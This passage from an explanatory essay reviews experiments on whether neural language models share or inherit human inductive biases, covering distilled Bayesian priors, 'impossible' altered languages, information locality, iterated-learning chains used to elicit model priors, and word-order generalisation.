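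English was a harder test, because it differs greatly from the languages the network had practised on. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children, an amount within the range that a young child hears. They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a network just as uncertain. The distilled network did only slightly better, scoring 19.66 against the ordinary network's 19.75. The benefit was greatest for small networks with little text and for large networks with a lot of it, while large networks with little text gained hardly anything. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports the biggest gain for small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text, which scored 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. The largest networks, trained on half of the text, scored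 22.7 with the prior and 23.4 without it.

The distilled network was also better at sentences with several nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which fits its prior's emphasis on repetition. But when McCoy and Griffiths removed one operation at a time from the prior, the effects on English only partly matched their predictions. They conclude that the method reliably transfers a bias to languages like those the network practised on, but has less predictable effects on other languages. Another comment on the paper, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, rejects the conclusion that the distilled network learns English rapidly.

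### A prior or only a good start

Critics also dispute that the network acquired a prior at all. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well and colleagues (2026) argue that the method only gives the network a favourable starting point. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network fitted its training strings more closely but became worse at predicting new ones, most clearly in languages with a wide variety of strings.

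A Bayesian learner that read the same ten strings again, and recognized them as repeats, would not change its beliefs, because it would have no new evidence. The network lost its preferences even though it had seen no counterexamples.

Well and colleagues also tested the network on strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, none with more than 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the original test, which used only the 25 most common strings. But it could predict where a string would end only for strings with up to 38 As, and training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any number of As. Still, 38 is more than twice the longest case in training, and people also have trouble with very long or deeply nested strings, so this failure alone does not make the network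 unlike a person.

In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) propose a different explanation of why the method works. They gave networks practice on 5,000 formal languages, favouring simple languages for some networks and complex ones for others. The networks given mostly complex languages learned about as well as the others, though they should have learned worse if practice biased a network towards the kind of language it practised on. Practice on a single language could help as much as practice on all 5,000 if that language required something useful, such as counting. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that could not develop a counter.

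Goodale and colleagues conclude that practice gives the network useful mechanisms rather than a preference for simplicity. McCoy and Griffiths removed operations such as repetition from the network's practice, but this does not rule out that conclusion, because a network that has never practised repetition would lack both the preference for it and the mechanism.

Starting weights that favour some generalisations are an inductive bias, whether or not they amount to a prior. But the criticism matters for the inheritance argument, because a network trained on human text might similarly acquire the ability to follow human patterns without the tendency to expect them. For example, it could count when the evidence required it, but not favour counting as a first guess in the same situations as people do.

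### A prior with no language in it

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich used a prior that had even less to do with human language. They trained a transformer with about 300 million weights only on sequences from small random programs. Each program has 8 to 32 connected units, whose values change according to randomly chosen formulas. Some units change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, so early events can affect the sequence much later. At each step the program outputs one byte, which has 256 possible values and is also the unit computers use to store text.

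Every training sequence came from a new program, so the network could not succeed by memorising any of them. It had to use the beginning of each sequence to predict the rest. After training it on 150 billion bytes, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich fixed the weights and gave the network Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Any improvement from then on was *in-context learning*, which means generalising from the input without changing the weights.

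The test measured how many bits the network needed on average to identify the next byte. A learner with no idea what comes next needs eight. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. The languages are hard to compare because a Chinese or Hindi character takes up three bytes and an English letter only one. A child who hears 12 million words a year hears 200,000 in six days.

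The result shows that a learner can find a lot of structure in a language without human biases or trillions of words of text. The network also compressed DNA, piano music and recorded speech better than standard compression programs did, so its biases were not specific to language. However, human language had a small indirect influence, because the researchers chose the settings of the random programs based on how well the resulting networks predicted real text.

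The network's predictions were still worse than those of ordinary language models. Average performance over all bytes is also a poor measure of whether a learner generalises as people do, because most bytes are easy to predict from spelling and common phrases. The rare sentences that distinguish one grammatical rule from another hardly affect the average.

### What the need for data shows

Griffiths and colleagues take language models' need for data as a sign that they lack human-like biases, and add that models trained on only as much language as a child receives have much less impressive abilities. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell also conclude that models lack these biases, based on tests with unnatural languages.

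A network that needs a lot of data to learn a language must lack some bias that would have helped, but this need not be a human bias. In the experiments with priors, both priors made networks learn faster, though neither came from measurements of people. Fast learning is also weak evidence that a network has human biases. In C-induction, a learner with strong biases that other people do not share will reach a conclusion quickly but often get it wrong.

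The need for so much data also comes from starting from scratch. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish networks that do this from networks already trained on large amounts of text, which can often learn a new task from a few examples in their input. They suggest that training on text can work as a form of meta-learning. This is plausible because a large collection of text contains many short passages with their own patterns, such as lists, tables and dialogues, and a network that picks up each pattern quickly will predict the rest of the passage better. The same model can therefore need trillions of words for its initial training but only three examples to learn something new afterwards.

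There is some direct evidence that biases change in this way. In slides for a seminar, the linguist Alex Warstadt (2023) describes a test in which a network learns from examples that nearly all fit both a linguistic rule and a superficial one, with at most 1% separating the two. New cases then show which rule the network has adopted. The preference for the linguistic rule grew smoothly with the amount of text the networks had been trained on beforehand. In terms of the worked example, the networks started as outsiders and needed fewer separating cases as they were trained on more text.

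This supports the third premise for a broad preference for grammar over surface patterns, but most of the biases the inheritance argument is about are much more specific. It is also uncertain how well ordinary training on text can replace deliberate meta-learning. Ordinary training did not work well in McCoy and Griffiths's experiments, although they used small networks and formal languages. Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that trained networks have the same inductive biases as people, and say that clear gaps remain.

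A network's preferences after training are evidence of inheritance only if it did not have them before. Even before training, a network's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. For instance, if a network and a child both favour words that stand close together, the network may have had that preference before training.

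## Which human-like preferences networks have before they see any language

To find out what a network favours before training, researchers start with random weights and train one copy on ordinary text and another on a version of the same text altered in a known way. They then compare how quickly and how well each copy learns to predict new sentences in its own language. Since neither copy has seen any language before, a difference in learning must come from the network's design, the training method or the languages themselves. Most of these studies use GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, because it takes little enough compute to train dozens of times.

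Many of the altered languages are *impossible*, meaning that linguists believe no child could acquire them as a first language. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If they were right, networks would begin with none of the biases that, in Chomsky's view, restrict human languages. Any such bias in a trained model would then have come from its text. Linguists cannot check directly which languages are impossible because, as Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, it would be deeply unethical to expose children only to such a language.

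### Scrambled, reversed and counting versions of English

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments that most later studies build on. They trained GPT-2 small on English text meant to resemble what a child might encounter, and on versions they had altered by rule. The table shows the main alterations, applied to an invented sentence.

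| Alteration | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | She keeps three old bikes in the garden shed |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | in She shed three old the keeps garden bikes |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | old shed She in keeps garden three the bikes |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within each group of three | three She keeps in old bikes shed the garden |
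| Even-odd | Every other word first, then the rest | She three bikes the shed keeps old in garden |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence backwards | shed garden the in bikes old three keeps She |
| Partial reversal | Everything after a randomly placed marker backwards | She keeps three # shed garden the in bikes old |
| Counting | The verb's ending comes four words late | She keep three old bikes in -s the garden shed |

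Averaged over five runs per language, ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffle and then the local shuffles, whose perplexity was higher when the groups were longer. Reversed English was much closer to ordinary English, and the counting rule made very little difference.

Overall perplexity is an insensitive measure of a rule that affects only a few words, so Kallini and colleagues also looked at the verb endings alone. The networks did learn to count to the right place for an ending, but they predicted it better when it came straight after the verb.

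Kallini and colleagues then examined how the networks kept track of whether a verb needed a singular or plural ending. They copied internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular subject and checked whether the network now predicted the plural ending. This showed where in the network the information was at each stage. Networks trained on the natural rule and those trained on the counting rules passed this information along much the same route, but the natural-rule networks developed that route earlier in training.

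Bowers and Mitchell think these results support Chomsky. The evidence he and his co-authors cited was Bowers and Mitchell's 2020 study of an older type of network. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn. The nine words of the example can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so shuffling them can add as much as 18.5 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove. The fixed shuffle follows a different arbitrary rule for each sentence length, and anyone would find many arbitrary orders harder to learn than one. The networks had little trouble with several of the other alterations, including partial reversal, which Bowers and Mitchell had devised.

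Bowers and Mitchell add that every learner must do badly on some kinds of data, because a bias that helps with one kind hurts with another. We should therefore expect networks to learn a few languages poorly, they argue, but if networks easily learn even one impossible language, they are not an adequate model of human learners. This is a good argument that networks don't share all of people's biases, but a weaker argument that they share none, since a network could learn reversed language as easily as ordinary language and still share some other preference with people.

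### Tests in other languages

English might be a special case, so Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the test with 12 languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences to keep the content the same. In 11 of the languages, the natural version had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every point they measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring words gave a very slightly lower perplexity, though the difference was well within chance.

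The separation was less clear in comparisons across languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the network than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. This does not mean much by itself, because real languages differ in ways that affect perplexity but not whether children can learn them.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each and got a different result. The natural version was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Many of the learning curves almost coincided, and fully reversed English and Italian were easier than the originals. The local shuffle, which swapped neighbouring words, was harder to learn than the natural version in eight of the nine languages, the most of any alteration. That result is suggestive at best, because chance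 alone would produce one at least as strong for one or more of the six alterations about 11% of the time.

It is unclear why the two studies disagree. Ziv and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, split text into words more simply and set up training differently. They admit that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that a real preference for human languages should not depend on them. Findings about reversed text are particularly inconsistent. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 small did far worse on reversed text than on natural text, although the study trained only one network on each.

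Joseph Greenberg noticed that languages use only some of the 24 possible orders of words like "these", "three", "old" and "books". English has "these three old books", but no known language normally uses the order "books three these old", though no known law of learning rules it out. Yang and colleagues rearranged such phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. The networks had no more difficulty with two unattested orders than with three attested ones. All five versions had lower perplexity than the natural text, though this difference was significant only in English.

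Yang and colleagues suspect that the rearranged text was more predictable, because natural English has exceptions such as "a beautiful five days", and forcing every phrase into one order removes them. They therefore ran a second test, comparing the probabilities each network assigned to natural and rearranged versions of new sentences. Networks trained on natural text assigned a higher probability to the version in their training order more reliably than networks trained on the two unattested orders did. But in English and Chinese they also had an advantage over networks trained on orders that are common in other languages, so rarity among the world's languages can explain only part of the advantage.

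In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) made even smaller changes, altering one feature of English or Japanese at a time. For example, they put English prepositions after their nouns but left the verb before its object. Networks often learned the altered languages more slowly but eventually did about as well on some measures. Because the networks had no biases specific to language, Xu and colleagues infer that general learning biases may explain some of the word-order patterns found across languages. However, when people checked the English versions, only 59% to 96% of the changes were correct, depending on the feature, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these errors could have caused some or all of the difference.

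Even a slight preference could matter. When each learner in a chain adopts the language it judges most probable and passes it on, a weak bias can make a pattern nearly universal. A language that a network learns almost as easily as English might still disappear if it were passed down a long line of such networks. Ziv and colleagues suggest adding this kind of cultural evolution to the experiments.

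### Nearby words predict one another

The alterations that made learning hardest in Kallini and colleagues' experiments moved related words apart. In "She keeps three old bikes", each word helps predict the next, but in a shuffled sentence the helpful words may be anywhere. *Information locality* is the tendency for words that predict one another to be close together. Human languages have a lot of it, probably because memory fades and speakers and listeners must process words as they come.

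Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, measured locality with *m-local entropy*. This is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a reader who remembers only the *m* − 1 symbols before it:

$$H_m = -\sum_{c} p(c) \sum_{y} p(y \mid c)\,\log_2 p(y \mid c)$$

Here *c* is a possible run of *m* − 1 symbols and *y* is a symbol that might follow it.

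Suppose that speakers of two tiny languages toss a coin three times to choose three letters, each *a* or *b*. Speakers of the first language say each letter twice in a row, while speakers of the second say the whole sequence twice. The letters *a*, *b*, *b* become "aabbbb" in the first language and "abbabb" in the second. Three coin tosses determine each sentence, so both languages have a total entropy of three bits per sentence.

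A reader who remembers one letter does much better in the first language than in the second. In the first, three of the five steps from one letter to the next always repeat the letter and the other two repeat it half the time, so the next letter is the same 80% of the time. The 2-local entropy is about 0.72 bits, ignoring the ends of sentences. In the second language the previous letter doesn't help, and the 2-local entropy is a full bit. Remembering two letters doesn't help either, because the reader has to remember what came three letters earlier.

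Someya and colleagues made 123 altered versions of a collection of newspaper text. They used only reversible alterations that kept each sentence the same length, so every version had the same total entropy as the original, which avoids the problem with random shuffles. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. For both kinds, 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in how well the networks predicted new text.

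The measure also explains why networks learn reversed text so easily. Reversing the newspaper text raised its 4-local entropy only from 2.92 to 2.98, because neighbouring words are still neighbours in a reversed sentence. The even-odd rule raised it to 3.76 and the fixed shuffle to 4.60. A network biased only towards locality would learn reversed English almost as easily as English, regardless of how natural it seems to people.

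To check that the result did not depend on English, Someya and colleagues generated 225 artificial languages from simple random machines. The networks again did worse on languages with higher local entropy. The evidence is still correlational, since languages that differ in local entropy may also differ in other ways. For example, many of the English alterations also break up phrases, and linguists such as Tim Hunter have argued that any account of locality must include phrase structure.

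McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, directly varied the distance between related symbols. They interleaved several sequences so that related symbols were always a fixed distance apart. In their most extreme language, the last eight symbols gave no information about the next one. For comparison, they placed the same sequences end to end, which kept related symbols together.

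GPT-2 small learned all of these languages almost perfectly, coming within 1% of the best possible score. It took longer when related symbols were separated, and generally longer still the farther apart they were. At least in these simple languages, locality affected how fast the network learned but not what it could eventually learn. In the earlier experiments, networks may have done worse on less local languages partly because they had not seen enough text to catch up. McInnerney and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that natural text contains mostly short-range connections and so gives networks less practice with long ones.

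This bias is surprising in a transformer, because its memory of earlier words does not fade. GPT-2 may have the bias because it predicts text from left to right, somewhat as people have to process speech. McInnerney and colleagues found no such delay in DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. But DeBERTa differs from GPT-2 in other respects, so this result does not confirm the explanation.

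Altered language seems to cause even less difficulty for large models that have already trained on a lot of text. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the fixed shuffle raised GPT-2's perplexity by 58%, but that of a 14-billion-weight model by only 17%. Partial reversal raised perplexity by 10% and 3%, respectively. The larger model had previously trained on about 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so the experiment shows how well a trained model adapts rather than which preferences an untrained one has. It does suggest that training on trillions of words of ordinary text does not make a model unable to learn unnatural languages.

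### The debate over *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

These experiments became part of a larger dispute when Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, published *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argued that language models can inform theories of human language, partly because the models' inductive biases match the structure of language in some ways. They replied to the article's many commentaries in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026).

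Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call large language models "useless for linguistics". They argue mainly that human grammar operates on phrases nested inside other phrases, while language models analyse strings of words. They say that children cannot acquire rules that depend on the linear order of words, such as putting a marker after the fourth word, whereas models learn such rules readily. They also point out that children go through stages of using structures that the adults around them do not use, and see nothing similar in how models learn.

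Futrell and Mahowald answer that a learner trained on strings can still discover nested structure, since children also hear a stream of sound and not a diagram of each sentence. One of their examples is the rule for forming English questions. In 2018, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks moved the first helping verb, where English speakers move the main clause's. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later trained networks on the same data to predict text, and these learned the human rule. Which rule an untrained network favours can therefore depend on its task as well as its design. But text prediction does not always lead to the human rule. The small transformers in *Do Neural Language Models Learn Like Children?* were also trained to predict text, and they did poorly on complex questions.

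Bolhuis and colleagues also cite brain imaging as evidence. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned real rules of a foreign language and invented rules based on counting words. A brain network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the two kinds of rule. Futrell and Mahowald reply that participants learned the invented Italian rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones.

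Adults may be able to solve a counting rule as a puzzle without treating it as language, so they could be equally accurate on natural and counting rules while processing them differently. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 processed both kinds of rule in a similar way internally. Brain scans are hard to compare with a network's internal activity, but this is some evidence that GPT-2 did not separate the two kinds of rule as people do.

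Elliot Murphy and colleagues made a different complaint in their commentary, quoted by Futrell and Mahowald, that models "do not infer grammar the way humans do". In one of the tests behind this claim, models had to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald say that even they were unsure how to answer, and that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues wanted. Lupyan (2025) adds in *Large language models have learned to use language* that models trained only to predict text seem unable to give explicit judgments of grammar, even though the probabilities they assign to sentences reflect grammatical knowledge. A test that requires such judgments therefore measures more than grammar. It also examines models after training, so it cannot show what biases they began with.

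Futrell and Mahowald say Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe Kallini and colleagues' 2024 results by claiming that only two of the altered languages were harder to learn than English, when all of them were. The disagreement is mostly about how large a difference has to be before it counts. Kallini and colleagues found English easiest throughout, but they describe the differences for the counting rules as quite minimal.

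The two sides disagree less on the main point than their language suggests. Futrell and Mahowald see the models' biases as soft preferences that make some languages easier to learn, whereas Chomsky's universal grammar sets firm limits. They do not claim that models share every human bias or can learn only human languages. Kallini and Potts propose to use networks' failures as well as their successes, by changing the networks' design until what is hard for people to learn is also hard for the networks. For instance, a network with a more limited memory might more strongly favour languages in which related words are close together. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) attempts this kind of change by giving a transformer starting weights meant to favour the structure of human language.

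### All, some or none

Untrained networks seem to share some human biases but not all. The evidence is strong only for locality, where it comes from several kinds of language and two kinds of network. Even this bias seems to affect only how fast networks learn, and a model that reads trillions of words has plenty of time to overcome it. If linguists are right about what people cannot learn, networks lack some other human biases. They learn reversed languages and counting rules with little difficulty, and they show little preference against orders of noun and adjective that no known language uses.

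This makes it inaccurate to say that networks learn from text without sharing any of people's innate endowment. Networks have no human biology, but a preference that comes from predicting the next word can have the same effect on what they learn as a limited memory, even though the two are different. The overlap may not be an accident. Engineers keep the designs that predict human text well, so they may have selected networks whose biases suit human languages. In that case, some human influence enters a network through its design, before training.

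How much this weakens the case for inheritance depends on the preference. Suppose there is an even chance that a model inherited a human-like preference from text, and that it would certainly show the preference if it had. Finding the preference raises the probability of inheritance to 91% if only 10% of networks would show it without inheriting it, but to only 56% if 80% would. Most networks would show a preference for keeping related words together anyway, so finding it is poor evidence of inheritance.

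A network with random weights cannot begin with preferences about particular concepts, such as grouping things by "green" instead of "grue" or putting whales with fish, because words are arbitrary symbols to it. If someone replaced every word in the training text with another, always making the same substitutions, a fresh network would on average learn the coded text just as well as the original. It might still favour certain patterns whatever the words were, such as a few broad categories over many narrow ones, and this could make its concepts look more human than the text alone would. Researchers could test for such a bias by training fresh networks on invented vocabularies, some with human-like categories and others with unnatural ones, much as they have done with word order.

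## Whether models generalise as people do or only repeat what people wrote

A trained language model can give human-like answers either because its training text already contains them or because it has acquired a human preference that it applies to cases the text leaves open. Only the second explanation would support the fourth premise of the inheritance argument, that networks take on human biases as ways of generalising.

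### When text leaves a question open

A text leaves a question open if two learners could predict the text equally well and still answer the question differently. Text settles whether emeralds are green or grue, so that question is not open. A question about an invented word can also be settled. A model that has never seen the noun "dax" will write "two daxes", because a learner that did not add the ending would predict English badly. But if the model learns only that a red square is a dax, its text may not determine whether a red circle or a blue square is more likely to be a dax too.

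Mistakes that models share with people are also ambiguous evidence. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they know the conclusion is true, even though it does not follow from the premises. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models make similar errors and suggests that they might be copying faulty inferences in their training text. People also learn a lot by imitation, so they may pick up some of these errors the same way.

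A decisive test would use material that cannot have been described in the model's training data, with examples that fit at least two generalisations equally well, one of which people prefer. It would also need a comparison model of the same design that had not been trained on the human text, because networks have some human-like biases before any training on language. Existing studies meet these conditions to very different degrees.

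### Retold stories

Psychologists have long studied memory with a version of the game of telephone, in which each participant retells a story to the next. Some kinds of content survive better than others. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took material from five such studies and asked an early version of ChatGPT to shorten it, then to shorten its own summary, and then to shorten the result once more. They ran five chains for each study.

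ChatGPT kept the same kinds of content that people did. Acerbi and Stubbersfield estimate that it retained details that fitted gender stereotypes about 6 percentage points more often than details that did not. The difference was about 12 points for negative over positive events, 32 for social over non-social information, and 52 for warnings about threats over other statements. ChatGPT also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could mean that he was helping her or robbing her.

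Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these biases to the training text, which was shaped by people remembering and passing on some things more than others. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* takes their result as a sign that the biases found in laboratories also exist in real culture.

This is weak evidence of an inherited way of generalising, because copying could explain it. ChatGPT's training text presumably included many summaries in which people kept the same kinds of details. A student's affair with a professor is also more important to a story than the weather, so any competent summary would include it. The stories came from published studies, so some of them may also have been in the training text. There was no comparison with a model trained without human text.

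ChatGPT also differed from people in some respects. People remembered gossip and other social information equally well, whereas ChatGPT favoured gossip. Early in the chain, people in the original study of stereotypes favoured details that went against the stereotype, but ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first step.

Later evidence suggests that the preference for negative content depends on the model or the instructions. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass texts through chains of 100 steps. Emotional language became milder, especially when it expressed morally charged negative emotions. The texts were different from the original stories, and the instruction was to share the important parts with another AI agent, so this was not a direct replication. A replication would need to give newer models the original stories and prompt.

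### Using a chain to find a model's prior

Iterated learning is a more systematic way to find a model's prior. If a chain of samplers converges to their shared prior, a chain in which every learner is the same language model should converge to that model's prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tested this with GPT-4. Each step used a new prompt and left the model's weights unchanged, unlike in chains where models train on one another's text.

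In one task, they asked GPT-4 what age a 20-year-old man might reach. If it answered 65, they drew a random age between 1 and 65, such as 51, and asked the same question about a man of that age. If it then answered 78, they drew the next age between 1 and 78, and so on. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps and treated the final answers as a sample from GPT-4's prior for how long men live.

The tasks also included the strength of causes, the bias of a coin, and quantities such as the lengths of films and poems. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths report that GPT-4's priors closely matched people's in overall shape and most common values, but often varied less. They made the comparison by eye because the human results were available only as graphs.

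Agreement between models and people about lifespans or films shows little about inductive biases, since text contains the relevant facts. The reigns of pharaohs are more revealing because people overestimate them, apparently with modern lifespans in mind. GPT-4's answers were more accurate, so in this case it had learned the facts without the human mistake.

The questions about causes are closer to a test of inductive bias. GPT-4 saw how often a gene was active in DNA fragments with and without a certain protein, then estimated how strongly the protein and the background causes affected the gene. People doing such tasks tend to expect the candidate cause to be strong but have no firm expectation about the background causes. The chains gave a similar prior for GPT-4.

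However, this prior helped only slightly in predicting GPT-4's answers to new questions. For causes that make an effect more likely, a Bayesian model using the prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a model that treated all strengths as equally likely beforehand. For causes that prevent an effect, using the prior raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.79 but also slightly increased the typical error.

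The coin task exposed a problem with the method. GPT-4 read how many of ten tosses had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Zhu and Griffiths then simulated ten tosses of a coin with the predicted bias for the next step. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4 expected coins to be extremely biased. They compare this result with the human chains in Reali and Griffiths's experiment on names for objects, but in the coin version of that experiment, people's predictions mostly moved towards an even split.

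Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show that a model could produce GPT-4's result without having any prior about coins. Suppose the model always repeats the proportion it has just seen. After 3 heads in 10 tosses, it predicts 30 in 100, and ten tosses of a coin with that bias might give 2 heads or 5. If ω is the number of heads at each step, its average over many chains does not change:

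$$E[\omega_i] = E[\omega_{i-1}]$$

Repeated chance changes nevertheless bring each chain eventually to 0 or 10 heads, where it stays. If all the chains began with 3 heads, the average must still be 3 at the end, so 30% of the chains finish with all heads and 70% with all tails.

A sampler's chains end up at the same distribution wherever they start, so Cui and Yu tested the models by varying the first number of heads. GPT-4o-mini's final answers depended on that number almost exactly as they would for a model that repeats proportions. The answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B did not follow this pattern. The two Claude models gave answers centred on an even split, as people do with coins, while Llama favoured low numbers of heads. Cui and Yu did not test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths used, so that version's apparent prior for biased coins could still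 be genuine. All the models passed the test on lifespans.

Researchers who measure a prior this way therefore need to check it by running chains from different starting points. Even an accurate measurement does not show that the prior came from human text. To show that, they would need to run the same chains on a model trained without human text. Zhu and Griffiths say it is unclear how models learn such priors.

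### Hypotheses written in English

Ellis's model of concept learning separates the hypotheses that language supplies from the probabilities that people assign to them. In the Number Game, where people guess which numbers belong to a hidden concept, a language model is given the example numbers and generates up to 100 descriptions, such as "powers of two". Ellis's model then translates each description into a short program that finds the numbers the description covers, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the description's posterior probability.

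Ellis tried two priors. One was the probability that a small language model assigned to the wording of each description, and the other was a formula fitted to people's judgments. For the Number Game, the language model's prior matched people fairly well and the fitted prior matched them very closely. When Ellis wrote the hypotheses in Python code instead of English, the match was much worse, even with a fitted prior. English therefore seems to contain useful information about which number concepts people find natural.

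Fitting the prior mattered much more for a harder task. In earlier research, 1,596 people learned 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, with about 20 people per concept. Some concepts, such as being the largest, involved comparing a shape with the others in its group. With a fitted prior, the model explained 81% of the variation in people's answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. It could also reproduce specific mistakes people made. When the true concept was an object that was both blue and the largest in its group, both people and the model seemed to learn "the largest blue object" instead.

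Ellis then tested the model, with the prior already fitted to the earlier data, against 16 new participants on two new concepts: shapes of the most common colour in their group and shapes of the least common colour. The model predicted that people would learn the first concept after two batches of examples and the second after four. People learned both quickly, needing three batches for the second. The model generalised to new material, but its preferences came partly from human judgments and not from text alone.

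The poor results without fitting don't prove that text lacks the human prior, because the probability of a sentence may not reveal it. Ellis found that the unfitted prior was very sensitive to wording. Suppose people find two concepts equally natural, but one has a single usual description with a probability of 0.001, while the other has ten equally good descriptions with probabilities of 0.0001 each. Scoring one description of each would make the first concept seem ten times as probable.

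Without the Bayesian steps, GPT-4's judgments differed clearly from people's in the Number Game. On the logical concepts, they matched people's judgments much less well than Ellis's model did. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and this result may not hold for newer ones.

### Phrases that the networks had never seen

Researchers can remove the answer to a question from the text a model learns from. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, did this for the order of words around a noun. English speakers say "these two dogs" and "two fluffy dogs", not "two these dogs" or "fluffy two dogs". Languages tend to put adjectives closest to the noun, numbers further away, and words like "these" furthest of all, whether the words come before the noun or after it. In one survey, 472 of 576 languages fitted this pattern.

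People also follow the pattern when they have no direct evidence for it. In experiments with artificial languages, they learn phrases that each contain only one such word, then have to combine two. They tend to keep the adjective closest to the noun, even if their native language goes against the pattern.

To give networks a similar problem, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld searched 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia for every sentence in which a noun had more than one kind of modifier. They found 148,367, about 2.5% of the total. They replaced each with versions that kept only one modifier, so that "these two dogs" would become "these dogs" and "two dogs". They then trained networks of three sizes, from 52 million to 350 million weights, five times each.

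The test used 150 pairs of phrases that differed only in the order of two modifiers. The smallest networks gave the usual English order a higher probability in 76% of pairs, the middle-sized ones in 73% and the largest in 70%. Guessing would give 50%. The larger networks were also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so we can infer little from these results about much bigger models.

One possible explanation is that the networks put a word next to the noun if the two often occur together. "Fluffy" is more closely tied to "dogs" than "two" is, because people count all sorts of things. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld measured these associations in the training text and found that, as expected, adjectives were the most closely tied to nouns, followed by numbers and then words like "these". But the associations correctly predicted the networks' choices for individual phrases only 52%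 to 54% of the time. The frequency of each type of word did not explain the results either.

Some indirect evidence remained in the text because Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did not count "the" as a modifier, so phrases like "the two dogs" could stay. A network that treated "these" like "the" would put "these" before a number. This may help explain why the preference was strongest for "these" with a number, at 94% in the two smaller sizes. But the same evidence should have helped just as much with "these" and an adjective, where the preference was weakest. People's preference is strongest for that combination, so the networks shared the direction of the human bias but not its relative strengths.

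No comparison model was trained without human text. Yang and colleagues found that some word orders that no known language uses are about as easy for untrained networks to learn as common ones, which suggests that the preference did not exist before training. But it could still be a preference for English order rather than for the general human pattern, since the two agree whenever modifiers come before the noun. Researchers could distinguish them by moving all the modifiers after the noun in the training text. The general pattern would then give "dogs fluffy two", while keeping the English order of modifiers would give "dogs two fluffy". Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger found in 2014 that English speakers who learn an artificial language of this kind prefer the first.

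### Descriptions of simple patterns

Kumar and colleagues tried to put human biases into a network directly by training it on people's descriptions. They used four-by-four boards of red and white tiles, with 65,536 possible boards in all. To find out which ones people consider natural, they covered one tile and asked a participant what colour it should be if a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the completed board with a different tile covered. This is Gibbs sampling with people in place of a computer, and it should produce boards in proportion to their probability under people's prior. The experiment had 272 participants and 100 chains, each of which went through all 16 tiles 15 times.

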